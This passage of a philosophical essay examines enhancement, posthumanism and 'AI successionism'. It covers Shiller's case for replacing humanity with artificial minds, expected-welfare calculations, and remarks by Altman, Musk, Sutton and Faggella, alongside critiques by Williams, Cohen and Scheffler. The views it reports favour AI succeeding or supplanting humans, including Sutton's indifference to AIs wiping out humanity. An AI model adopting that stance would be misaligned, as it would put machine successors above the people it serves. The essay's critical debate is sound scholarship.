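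Strict utilitarianism, which counts everyone's well-being equally, could require our own extinction. If a posthuman life contained twice the welfare of a human one, a posthuman population slightly more than half the size of ours would have more welfare in total. If people stood in the way of that better future, they would have a duty to give way to it, and doing so would not count as heroic.

People who favor enhancement for its ordinary benefits might say that they aim for healthier children and that a new species would be an unintended side effect. Rueda thinks that anyone who takes the far future seriously can't use this excuse, because they must weigh the effects they can foresee as well as the ones they want.

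He states the principle in order to reject it. Many people would refuse to take part, so the likely result is two populations living side by side, with new hierarchies and possibly violence. Generations of humans, as well as laboratory animals, would suffer for the sake of beings who might never exist. An asteroid or a nuclear war could end the project halfway. We also don't know what posthumans would value. Transhumanists themselves often say that we can no more imagine posthuman life than a chimpanzee can imagine ours. If so, we are poorly placed to design it. Posthumans might even find their own lives disappointing and try to replace themselves in turn.

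The objections about cost and conflict would be weaker if the change were cheap and voluntary. The objection about values is more fundamental, because it also threatens Bostrom's argument that posthuman lives would contain more of what we already value. But if we can't tell what would be good for posthumans, we also can't be confident that their lives would be worse than ours. Rueda allows that stepping aside for a better species might be called admirable without being a duty, though he thinks his objections count against that view too.

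### Limits and gifts

The Catholic Church published two documents on these questions in 2026. The first, *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, is by the International Theological Commission, a body of theologians who advise the Vatican. The commission's president, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, authorized its publication on 9 February with the approval of Pope Leo XIV. The second is an encyclical, a papal letter with greater authority, released on 25 May. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives the encyclical's subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". The pope signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on workers in the industrial age. He has described AI as part of another industrial revolution and as a challenge to human dignity, justice and labour.

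The encyclical, then, sets out to safeguard the person. In the commission's account, a person's dignity is a free gift from God, which nobody builds or earns, but each of us has to make something of that gift, in freedom and among other people. The commission sees a "naive and arrogant" presumption in transhumanism's aim of overcoming ageing and death by redesigning human beings. It uses "posthumanism" to mean the school of thought that denies there is a distinct human form worth preserving, and regards this as a kind of escapism that begins by devaluing the human.

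The commission warns against both resigning ourselves to frailty and denying it, and it wants Christians to take up whatever is good in science. Its case for limits starts from the observation that human beings know they are finite and therefore long for the infinite. They can treat the finite world as all there is, flee into a false infinity, try to accept being finite, or live with the tension in the hope of a fulfilment that comes as a gift. Technological immortality is a flight into a false infinity, because it would offer more and more of a finite life to people whose longing, on this account, only God can satisfy.

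Christians and transhumanists agree that death should not be the end. Christians hope to share in the life of the risen Christ, and the commission titles its conclusion "The gift of divinisation as true humanisation". The two sides disagree about whether people can bring about this change themselves or can only receive it as a gift. The commission holds that no "substitution or suppression of the human" can resolve the tension between the finite and the infinite.

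Several of its premises require faith: that dignity comes from God, that our longing for the infinite has a real object, and that Christ's resurrection fulfils that longing. An atheist can accept others, such as that people know they will die, that they become who they are among other people, that market forces often decide whom a technology helps, and that nobody has to earn basic dignity. The threshold view leads to much the same conclusion about dignity, because it also gives a brilliant person no higher status than anyone else. But an atheist could accept all this and still want to live to three hundred. The argument relies on faith mainly to get from "we are finite" to "we should not try to engineer our way out of it".

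The bioethicist Leon Kass, quoted by Bostrom, makes a secular version of the appeal to gifts when he asks for particular respect for "the special gift that is our own given nature". Bostrom replies that nature's gifts are sometimes poisoned, and gives cancer, dementia and our readiness to torture and kill as examples. This is a strong answer to anyone who treats the natural as good in itself, but a weaker one to the commission, which believes the giver is God and doesn't want to keep every natural weakness. The commission still needs a way to separate the frailty we should accept from the frailty doctors should cure, and ageing is hard to place in either group. Other arguments for limits don't depend on a giver. Bernard Williams argued in the 1970s that an endless life would eventually become unbearably tedious, though this is a claim about human character and might be false.

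### What parents and surgeons can do now

Couples who use IVF can choose among their embryos with polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in the journal *Cell* that choosing the embryo with the best score would add about 2.5 centimetres of height or 2.5 IQ points over the average embryo, with a wide margin of error. In October 2024 *The Guardian* reported that the US start-up Heliospect Genomics was offering to test 100 embryos for up to $50,000 and claimed a gain of more than six IQ points. Even that gain is smaller than the usual difference between siblings. Selection also adds nothing new to the gene pool, since the parents could have conceived the same child by chance.

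Heritable gene editing could add something new, but researchers have barely begun to use it in people, and many countries forbid it. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, targeting one gene out of roughly 20,000 to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later, and no other such births appear to be publicly known.

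Brain implants have so far gone mainly to people with paralysis or other serious conditions. The best-known company, Elon Musk's Neuralink, first implanted its device in a person in January 2024 and reported 21 people in its trials in January 2026. The device has 1,024 electrodes, while the human brain has some 86 billion neurons. In a 2023 study at Stanford, a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produced 62 words a minute through implants that read her attempts to talk. This was a record at the time, but ordinary conversation runs at about 160. Healthy people have little reason to accept the surgery, which, as Erler and Müller note, can cause bleeding, infection and brain damage. Some Chinese schools have tried headbands meant to measure pupils' attention from outside the skull, but critics question their reliability.

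None of this comes near a posthuman capacity in Bostrom's sense, and *Edited descendants* is much further away. Neanderthals and the ancestors of people alive today had children together after about half a million years apart, so a few edited genes will not stop people from interbreeding. Deliberate editing could work faster than evolution, but each new round would still have to wait for children to grow up. The kind of loss Agar fears could come long before a new species, because people can become strangers to one another while still able to have children together.

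### Altman's merge

Computers can improve without a new generation having to grow up, which is one reason people in the AI industry talk about merging with them. In 2005, Kurzweil predicted that AI would reach the human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026).

In 2017 Altman argued for merging people with machines. Unless we destroy ourselves first, he wrote, somebody will build machines cleverer than people. Two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, because only one can be. He thought it would be better for everyone to be on one team whose members care about each other's well-being, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". Musk has reasoned similarly about brain implants. Erler and Müller observe that the details of how anyone would be augmented so radically remain much less clear than the ambition.

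One weakness is that a merge ends the conflict only if everybody joins. If some people refuse or can't afford it, the merged and the unmerged may be the next two species to compete. The machine half may also outgrow the human half. Altman stresses that hardware improves exponentially and brains don't. Suppose a person and her machine contribute equally to their joint thinking at first, and the machine's contribution doubles every year while hers stays the same. After ten years she supplies one part in 1,025. She might still be in charge, as a rider can steer a much stronger horse. If she isn't, the merge has led gradually to *AI successors*, even though a human being is still part of the system.

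Altman also uses the word very broadly. He thinks a merge could mean electrodes in our brains, or that we all become "really close friends with a chatbot". He argues that it has already begun because phones tell us what to do and social media feeds determine how we feel. But befriending a chatbot doesn't raise anyone's capacities, and being unable to put down a phone is a loss of self-control. Neither is a step towards the posthuman life that Bostrom describes.

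Altman's later statements are gentler. In a June 2025 post quoted by TechRadar, he wrote that "the merge happens slowly". In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a brain-interface start-up he co-founded, which raised $252 million in its first round, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*. Merge Labs describes its aim as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). On 1 May 2026 Altman tweeted that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them".

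*The Nation* treats the tweet as an attempt to calm the public after years of saying something else. The tweet is more soothing than the 2017 post but doesn't contradict it. Altman recommended merging in 2017 as the alternative to being superseded, and someone who merges with a machine has, in a sense, been augmented. The tweet leaves out how far the augmenting should go. In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* about the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge, in which we upload our brains to the cloud, and added, "I'd love that."

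## Would it be a loss if better beings replaced us?

Altman wanted people to merge with machines so that machines would not supersede them. Some philosophers and AI researchers think it would be fine, or even good, for machines to supersede us, as long as they were better than we are. The novelists Samuel Butler and George Eliot and the playwright Karel Čapek wrote about humans creating their own successors before computers existed, according to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of speculation about evolving machines. In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller argued that we ought to deliberately create our successors.

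### Shiller's argument

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, relies on five premises, though he doesn't number them:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out what spoils human lives, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy. Artificial creatures could therefore live much better lives than ours.
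3. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that keep humans alive would produce more well-being if they went to these creatures.
4. We could hand over to them without much cost to anyone now alive.
5. If we can make future generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we should, even when that changes which beings will exist.

If all five are true, once we can build such creatures, we should end our species and leave the planet's resources to them.

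Nobody would have to die early, since Shiller rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be much smaller than the one before, or people could have artificial children instead of biological ones, and the last humans would have those children for company. The result would roughly match the test case *AI successors*. Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves is the "good and decent thing" for us to do as a species. He leaves open whether we have a duty to do it, and he allows that people may have a right to keep having biological children. In a footnote, he adds that it is about as plausible that we should also remove all animal life from the Earth, because wild animals suffer so much.

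Shiller takes the first two premises for granted. In the second, he imagines designers who choose a creature's traits and leave out the vices. But developers today train their systems on enormous amounts of human writing, vices included, and then try to correct the result. He could answer that someone only has to solve this problem eventually. He also considers the objection that people can't live well without limits and struggles, and replies that we could build creatures that have them too.

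Shiller does argue for the fifth premise. Nearly everyone agrees that we shouldn't make ourselves a little richer by ruining the climate for later generations. But our choices about energy also affect who meets whom and which children are born. The people living in the hotter world would not have existed if we had polluted less, so they can't say we made them worse off. If ruining the climate is still wrong, it must be because we chose a worse future over a better one. He then asks how choosing the worse future could be wrong unless we had an equally good reason to choose the better one.

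This argument is strong if "future generations" means our descendants, but it is less clear that it covers beings we build to take their place. Parents who ought to give their children a better life don't do so by giving the money to a neighbour's happier children. Shiller would say that artificial creatures would *be* our children, and that being made of silicon makes no moral difference. He compares his view with Savulescu's principle about choosing the child with the best prospects, which Rueda extended to posthumans. So a lot depends on whether the successors would be ours, and they wouldn't become ours just by having more well-being.

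### Ten billion humans or fifty billion successors

Suppose we can either keep ten billion humans, each with a welfare of 60, or use the same resources for fifty billion successors with a welfare of 90 each. We aren't sure that the successors would be conscious. Call the probability that they would be *p*, and count their welfare as zero if they aren't. The expected totals are:

Humans: 10 billion × 60 = 600 billion

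Successors: *p* × 50 billion × 90 = *p* × 4,500 billion

The two are equal when *p* is 600/4,500, or about 13%. Anyone who simply adds up expected welfare should therefore replace humanity if the successors have more than about a 13% chance of being conscious.

The table shows how the threshold moves when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption changed | Replacement wins once *p* passes |
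|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| The successors' lives are only as good as ours | 20% |
| Humanity's existence is worth an extra 600 billion, apart from anyone's welfare | 27% |
| There are only ten billion successors | 67% |

The result depends much more on how many successors there are than on how well they live. Even if their lives were a good deal worse than ours, with a welfare of 13 each, fifty billion of them would have a total of 650 billion, which would still favor replacement if they were certain to be conscious. This is a version of what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with wonderful lives. *Eigenism* (2026) points out that digital minds might be cheap to run and quick to multiply, so anyone who adds up welfare will feel what the paper calls the "temptation of replacement". Shiller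 doesn't commit himself to adding up totals. If we care only about how good each life is, the threshold is closer to 67%.

The calculation also treats a gamble as equal in value to its average result. At a probability of 14%, replacement has an expected total of 630 billion, 5% more than keeping humanity, but it also has an 86% chance of leaving a world in which nobody ever feels anything again. Someone with thousands of worlds could take that bet repeatedly and come out ahead, but we have only one. The successors might also be conscious and miserable. If the chance of that is 10%, and their welfare would then be −90, the probability that they are conscious and happy must exceed 23% for replacement to have the higher expected total.

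Another assumption is that we must choose now. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the successors would be conscious, and that by waiting we could find out for certain. Replacing humanity today has an expected total of 900 billion. If we wait, there is a 20% chance that we learn they would be conscious and get 4,500 billion, and an 80% chance that we learn they wouldn't be and keep our 600 billion. The expected total is then 1,380 billion, so waiting is better unless the delay itself reduces the expected total by more than 480 billion. But waiting helps only if we can expect to learn something, and nobody yet has a reliable test for machine consciousness.

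If we count only effects on people who will exist whatever we choose, we leave out the successors, who lose nothing if we never make them. We also leave out nearly all future humans, for the same reason. The choice then depends on how the handover would affect people alive now. Some would miss having children, and some might enjoy being looked after by machines. If they would lose more than they gained, then on this view we shouldn't hand over to the successors, however happy the successors would be.

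That is a simple way to reject Shiller's fifth premise, but it removes any objection to *Dying out* based on the welfare of the people who would have come later, as long as everyone alive is content to be the last. It also makes it hard to explain what is wrong with ruining the climate for people who would never have existed if we hadn't ruined it.

### Predicting it, accepting it and wanting it

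Larry Page made his remark about digital life and cosmic evolution at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Musk disagreed, and Page accused him of "speciesism", or prejudice in favour of one's own species.

Other people have since said similar things in public. Richard Sutton, who won computer science's highest prize, the Turing Award, in 2025, thinks of AIs as our children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which reproduces part of a *Wall Street Journal* article, quotes him asking whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. When the reporter asked if he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he said, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." Parents have no such button, but we would stop a grown-up child who planned to kill everybody, and our reasons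 would have nothing to do with DNA.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, thinks the purpose of building advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", meaning an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. In September 2025 he organised an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella told the attendees that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch carrying this flame. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame further and experience kinds of bliss that we can't imagine, we should let it.

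Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. He got loud applause, but the audience didn't agree about everything. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist looked forward to a merger of humans and AI that only a select group would survive. A researcher from a large AI company didn't mind if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human text and so the human spirit would live on. But libraries also contain human text, and few people would say that humanity had survived if only its libraries were left.

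Faggella's argument depends on the machines being conscious, since otherwise they couldn't carry on what he wants to preserve. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that our successors should also be separate individuals and have art, philosophy and curiosity. On this view, machines that studied physics only to make more paperclips would be a poor substitute for us.

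These people don't all have the same attitude to replacement. A person can predict that machines will replace us and dread it. It seems the researcher at the drinks wouldn't mind it. Shiller and Faggella think that under the right conditions we should want it.

It is hard to tell whether Musk would consider our replacement a loss. In August 2014 he tweeted his hope that we are "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls. Early in 2026 he said that humans *are* just the bootloader, according to The News International's *Elon Musk* (2026). On 5 October 2026 he posted that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes the post and some reactions to it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called it terrifying that the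 richest man in the world was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI also took Musk to mean that we are building a successor species.

In the milder reading of IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), Musk recast an old warning as a possible success but remained worried about safety. Some of his other statements are clearly predictions. He told *The Economist* in 2026 that humans may not stay in charge, since it is hard to imagine a chimpanzee in charge of us. Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* reports that he put the chance of AI contributing to human extinction at 10 to 20% and described going from exhilaration to terror within a day. According to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026), he said on a podcast on 1 December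 that he wanted a future in which both humanity and AI develop.

Musk has gone from hoping that we are not a bootloader to describing how a bootloader might succeed, but he hasn't said that he wants people to disappear. The metaphor doesn't imply it either, since a bootloader stays on the disk, intact but unused, after the computer has started up. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), a blogger's commentary on an earlier interview, concludes that Musk will be satisfied if the AIs are conscious and intelligent, whether or not humans survive. It also warns that he often says things that aren't true, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one post.

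### What the label leaves out

Vox calls people who think AI is our rightful heir "AI successionists". Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that this name draws attention away from a larger group, who want posthumans to take over rather than machines built from scratch. These posthumans would be made from humans through enhancement or uploading, and people in the group expect to be among them. Torres thinks readers who hear only about AI successionists will assume that everyone else in Silicon Valley wants *Homo sapiens* to last.

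Torres's examples include Altman, who signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitised after his death, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei has written that uploads might one day help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", though he says they also carry risks.

Torres distinguishes creating or becoming posthumans from letting them replace us. Someone who wants the first without the second holds what Torres calls the coexistence view, which is roughly a hope for *Mixed world*. Torres thinks this hope is implausible because posthumans would have little reason to keep ordinary humans, who would be useless to them and would use up resources they could spend on something else.

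Torres is right about the label, but this is less of a criticism of Vox than Torres suggests, because the article itself says that some people at the symposium were transhumanists, who hope to keep a version of humanity going on different hardware. The claim about coexistence is a prediction and might well be correct, since humans have wiped out many species without disliking them. But we also spend money on protecting pandas, which do nothing for us. And if coexistence turned out to be impossible, the people who had hoped for it would have been naive, which is different from having favoured extinction all along.

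### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit tries to explain the appeal of successionism. Memetics treats ideas as things that are copied from mind to mind, so catchy or comforting ones spread whether or not they are true.

According to Kulveit, many people who build AI believe their work might end in disaster, but they also want to think well of themselves. This conflict gets worse as very powerful AI gets closer, and it is worst for those who work on such AI or have friends who do. They will therefore welcome a story in which people working on AI are heroes on the right side of history and the future turns out well. Successionism is one such story, because it makes even the end of humanity a happy ending. Kulveit thinks they more commonly tell themselves that the good guys had better build AI first, or that the risk isn't very high.

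This may be true of many people at the symposium, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. People can believe true things for comforting reasons. A mother may believe her son is talented because she loves him, and he may in fact be talented. The beliefs of successionism's opponents could be explained by their motives too. Someone might believe AI will kill everyone partly because it is exciting to know a terrible secret, and we would still have to look at the arguments.

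Kulveit's account affects how much weight we should give to the number of people who think replacing humanity would be good. If many AI engineers come to think so, their agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement of people who had no need to believe it. The account doesn't affect whether Shiller's premises are true.

### Going extinct and being extinct

In a 2023 book on the history and ethics of human extinction, Torres distinguished *going* extinct from *being* extinct. Going extinct is the process, which may involve pain, fear and early death, and being extinct is the state that follows. Some philosophers think extinction is bad only if the process is, so a painless and voluntary extinction would be no loss. Others think being extinct is a further loss, however it came about.

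Shiller designed his proposal to leave little to object to in the process. A critic has to show either that the end of humanity would be a loss even if our successors were happy, or that the process could not be as gentle as he imagines.

Torres considers the second possibility in an article on the Singularity. Torres thinks that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people would oppose handing power to superintelligent AI or to digital posthumans, and asks how the few who want it could get their way without a war. Torres doesn't cite a survey for this, but far fewer opponents would be enough to make the handover violent. Shiller can reply that he never recommended a handover under those conditions, but then his proposal couldn't be carried out until nearly everybody agreed, which may never happen.

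### Taking our own side

Bernard Williams defended partiality to humans in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He imagines benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who come to Earth. They know a great deal about us and conclude that things would go better if they removed us. Some humans might consider the aliens' reasons and agree. Williams thinks the right question to ask these humans is which side they are on.

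Critics compare favouring humans to racism, since both involve siding with one's own group. Williams replies that racists usually feel they have to justify themselves with a false claim, for instance that the other race is stupid, whereas "she's a human being" is a good reason to help someone without any further theory about what humans can do. He thinks we can favour each other because humans matter to us, without believing that they matter most to the cosmos. Vox takes a similar view when it says that value is always value *to* someone.

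Shiller's best answer is that, in his proposal, we would make the decision ourselves rather than have aliens arrive and remove us. Everyone alive would live out a full life among successors we had made. We wouldn't be betraying the humans who would otherwise have been born, because they don't exist. If the successors love us and we love them, they may be on our side too.

I think Williams shows that refusing to step aside would not be a mistake. It is harder to find an argument in his essay that choosing to step aside would be. Shiller doesn't claim that we have a duty to replace ourselves, so they disagree less than it first appears. Williams would still reject Shiller's demand for a weightier justification before our attachment to humans counts, a justification Shiller says nobody can find.

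### Keeping what we have

Frick thinks we have reason to sustain humanity because it has final value, meaning value for its own sake, not because extra people would add happiness. We might want tigers to survive for their own sake without wanting as many tigers as possible, and we might want a language to survive even if its speakers would be just as happy speaking another one. Similarly, Frick thinks we can value humanity, with its art, science and sense of right and wrong, without valuing each additional person.

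A defender of replacement can argue that if the successors have the art, science and morality on that list, then whatever made humanity valuable will continue, and there will be more of it. On this view, Frick gives us a reason to make sure the successors are worthy, but no reason to prevent them from succeeding us.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the most useful reply to this in his essay "Rescuing Conservatism", though he was not writing about AI. Cohen thought we have a reason to keep an existing valuable thing even if we could replace it with something better. If a builder offered to knock down a medieval church and put up a slightly lovelier one, we would be right to refuse. Someone who accepted would care about the beauty of churches but not about any particular church. In a LessWrong discussion, *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a contributor describes a perfect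 forest, with peaches, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes, but wouldn't want to replace all existing forests with it.

Cohen allowed that a big enough improvement could justify a swap, and Shiller promises a very big one. In the example above, if the successors were certain to be conscious, humanity's existence would have to be worth an extra 3,900 billion to make up the difference, which is six and a half times the welfare of everybody in it. A follower of Cohen could reasonably refuse to say how big an improvement would be enough, just as someone can reasonably refuse to sell a family photograph for any sum they expect to be offered without having worked out a price. But if the reason to keep humanity can be outweighed at all, there must be some gain that would outweigh it.

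It is also unclear which existing thing Cohen's argument would have us preserve. It can't be the people alive now, because they will die whether or not we are replaced, and the argument doesn't tell us to stop having babies to preserve the present population. It must be something that continues as people come and go, like a forest. Ines would say it is the species, and Tom would say it is the family line. *AI successors* ends both, so both could object to it, but they would still disagree about *Edited descendants*.

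Still, Cohen's principle has the advantage that it would let the successors stay. Shiller's argument would apply to them as well as to us, so nothing good would be kept for long if something better could replace it. If the successors could build creatures with even better lives, they ought to step aside, and so should whoever came after them.

### Those who come after us

Samuel Scheffler's objection begins with people who are alive now. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* describes Scheffler's best-known thought experiment. You will live a long, normal life, but you know that an asteroid or similar disaster will destroy all human life thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks this knowledge would devastate you. Looking for a cure for cancer would seem pointless if nobody would be left to need it, and so would much else we do partly for the future. In a second case,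 nobody dies early but everyone has become infertile, and he expects much the same despair.

Scheffler concludes that much of the meaning in our lives depends on our assumption that other people will come after us. We also want those people to do well. In a later book, quoted in *How To Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (2018), he writes that we are not "concerned solely with humanity's bare survival".

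If he is right, Shiller's fourth premise is doubtful, because a handover that took the point out of people's lives would do them more than a little harm. This holds even if we count only the people who exist anyway. The objection depends on how people would feel. Danaher says that he shares Scheffler's reaction and admits that readers who don't will probably be unmoved.

Danaher nevertheless uses Scheffler's idea to argue *for* making artificial beings. He thinks we need "human-like beings" to come after us, but they would not have to be *Homo sapiens* as long as they saw the world much as we do and cared about similar things. If they were also tougher than us, they would be more likely to last, so they might be a safer source of meaning than human children. Shiller wants artificial creatures because their lives would be good, whereas Danaher wants them because they would make our lives now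 more meaningful.

This argument works better for some projects than for others. A novelist might be happy to have artificial readers. But Danaher wants artificial offspring that are well protected from disease, so they would have little use for a cure for cancer. The more they improve on us, the less they will need our work. Someone trying to keep a small language alive for her grandchildren would also get little comfort from hearing that machines will be able to speak it. Danaher's argument doesn't require humans to stop having children, though, since people could have both biological and artificial offspring.

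### If extinction could not be avoided

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) think that we should prevent human extinction because humans together have "absolute intrinsic value" as conscious and rational beings. They draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who argues that if nothing beyond the Earth has value, then life here is important on a cosmic scale. But if we could see that we were going to fail, because the climate kept getting worse or one incurable virus followed another, they think we should make artificial heirs to try to save part of what would otherwise disappear.

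These heirs would be humanoid robots that learned to imitate our most important characteristics. Lavazza and Vilaça were partly inspired by *Klara and the Sun*, Kazuo Ishiguro's novel about an artificial companion for a child. People would have to decide which human characteristics to pass on, and they would probably disagree, with little time for a democratic decision. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest letting an algorithm choose. That seems an odd way to settle what was best about humanity, because somebody would first have to tell the algorithm what to look for, and people would disagree about that too.

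The plan would work only if the disaster were slow. A nuclear war would leave no time to build heirs, unless people had already built some and kept them ready. A hostile superintelligence might prevent the plan altogether, though Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that it could itself be a "super-successor", since humans would have created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who murdered his brother and still had descendants, some good and some bad. Torres's paperclip machine is a reason to doubt the comparison, because humans could have built and trained it too, and it would preserve hardly anything we cared about.

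Lavazza and Vilaça say that heirs should at least be conscious or rational. They even see some point in heirs with no experiences, because these could preserve our knowledge and skills and show them to any aliens who came to Earth. Faggella's flame would have gone out in that case, and on Greaves's account the outcome would normally still be an existential catastrophe. But the alternative here is *Dying out*, so most of the objections to Shiller don't apply. Cohen's reason to keep an existing thing can't be a reason to keep what we are certain to lose, and building an heir in these circumstances isn't taking the aliens' side against us. Scheffler's doomed people might also find some comfort in teaching the heir.

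## Does living through technology wear away what makes us human?

People who say that technology is wearing away our humanity usually mean that we are already moving towards *Dependent humans*, the case in which people can't think, make things or relate to one another without technology. Their reason is that devices and software do more and more of these things for us.

The word "can't" covers several conditions. A pianist who hasn't played for a year has lost some skill but could recover most of it with a few weeks of practice. Someone who has never had a lesson has no skill to recover but could still learn. Someone with severe brain damage may be unable to learn at all. The people in *Dependent humans* are biologically the same as us, so a baby born among them could presumably learn to reason if someone taught it. Unlike the victims of a virus that removes reason, they still have the capacity,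 but they have lost the skills and perhaps everyone who could teach them.

The claim is that heavy use of technology makes people lose skills or never learn them, and that this could continue until hardly anyone is left to pass the skills on.

### Vallor on "superhuman" AI

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, thinks some of the damage comes from the way people talk about AI. At a conference in 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who warns that we could lose control of "superhuman" AI, how a machine without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could be superhuman just because it solves problems faster. "Superhuman" means more than human, so the word fits such a machine only if being human is just solving problems. People who get used to the word may start to see themselves as mere problem solvers and value their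 own judgment less.

A crane has superhuman strength, but builders don't feel diminished by it. Bengio could say that he uses "superhuman" in the same way, for a machine that beats us at particular things, and that a machine with no feelings could still outmanoeuvre us. Vallor agrees with him that powerful and unreliable AI is dangerous. Her best reply is that many people think intelligence is the point of being human, while nobody ever thought that about lifting. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and it would be easy to start measuring people by the same standard.

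AI has become much better at tasks since Vallor wrote, but her argument is about everything other than tasks, so this doesn't affect it. Her claim that an AI tool is "dark inside" is more open to dispute. She also gives a reason to expect that the word changes how people see themselves, which is weaker than evidence that it does.

Her argument is most useful when applied to something ordinary, such as a school essay. Teachers set essays because they hope that writing one will teach the student to think. A student who gets a chatbot to write it still has an essay to hand in but may lose that chance to learn, and a school that looked only at the finished page would not notice.

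### People have always used tools

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king complains that writing will make people forgetful. The king had a point, since few people today could recite an epic poem from memory. But writing also preserves ideas, including the king's complaint, which we know from Plato's text.

The philosopher Andy Clark thinks that relying on tools is part of human nature. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that we have always built "hybrid thinking systems" out of our brains and whatever else was to hand. In 1998 he and David Chalmers imagined a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory, because it does what other people's brains do for them. *Enacting Media*, an article on media and the mind, lists some conditions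 for this: the tool has to be reliable, trusted and within reach.

Bernard Stiegler, a French philosopher, made a similar claim about the whole species. In *Technics and Time* he retold a Greek myth in which Epimetheus gives claws, fur and speed to the animals and has nothing left for humans, so his brother Prometheus steals fire and the crafts to make up for it. Stiegler took this to mean that no complete human being existed before tools. He argued that we became human by making things, and that because flints, books and recordings outlast their makers, each generation can inherit experiences it didn't live through.

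But Stiegler also worried that people would lose skills. He thought every technique of memory is both a remedy and a poison, as Plato suspected writing was. When a weaver's knowledge is built into a power loom, the worker who tends the loom no longer needs to know how to weave. Stiegler feared that people were losing their knowledge of how to live in the same way.

Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher who helped develop the theory of technological mediation, rejects the idea that humans and technology are separate. His best-known example is the ultrasound scan. It shows parents the fetus, but it also makes the fetus a possible patient, and the parents may have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. They did not have that responsibility before, and they can't avoid it by refusing the scan, because refusing is now a decision too. Verbeek doesn't regard such influence as foreign to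 us, but he thinks we should try to steer it.

If these three are right, depending on tools does not in itself make anyone less human. Some kinds of dependence could still be harmful, just as some foods are poisonous even though people have always depended on food.

Generative AI may also differ from Otto's notebook, which contains only what Otto put in it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo argue in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a system that suggests the next sentence can help form what the writer means to say. They call the result "midtended" because it falls between what a person intends from within and what a tool carries out. A friend who finishes your sentences does something similar, but much less often than an AI system can.

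### What makes reliance harmful?

To call some reliance on technology harmful, but not reliance on glasses or writing, we need a way to tell them apart. One test is whether the ability returns when the tool is gone. If you lose your glasses, you see about as well as if you had never worn them. If you lose your phone, you will have forgotten your friends' numbers but could relearn them in an afternoon. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as losing a skill through disuse, and says that resuming practice is, in principle, a simple remedy. But this would not help people who never learned the skill.

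Clark might object that this test is unfair. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, testing his memory without it is like removing part of someone's brain and then marking her down. The objection has some force, since what usually matters is how well people do with the things they normally have. But people are more likely to lose a notebook, or software whose maker goes bankrupt, than part of their brain, so it still matters what they can do on their own.

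Another test is whether anybody still has the ability. The anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich describe how an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit in northern Greenland. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows, and they went without them for decades, although both would have been very useful. Their brains had not changed, but they regained the skills only when Inuit from Baffin Island, who still knew how to make both, arrived in the 1860s and taught them.

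The remaining test is whether people would endorse the change if they understood it. Most of us would not trade writing for the memory of a Homeric bard, so the king in Plato's *Phaedrus* was right that writing would weaken memory but wrong to object to it. The best judges are people who know both conditions, such as someone who can do long division and also owns a calculator. People who have never had an ability may not know what they are missing, so their contentment is weaker evidence in favor of the change.

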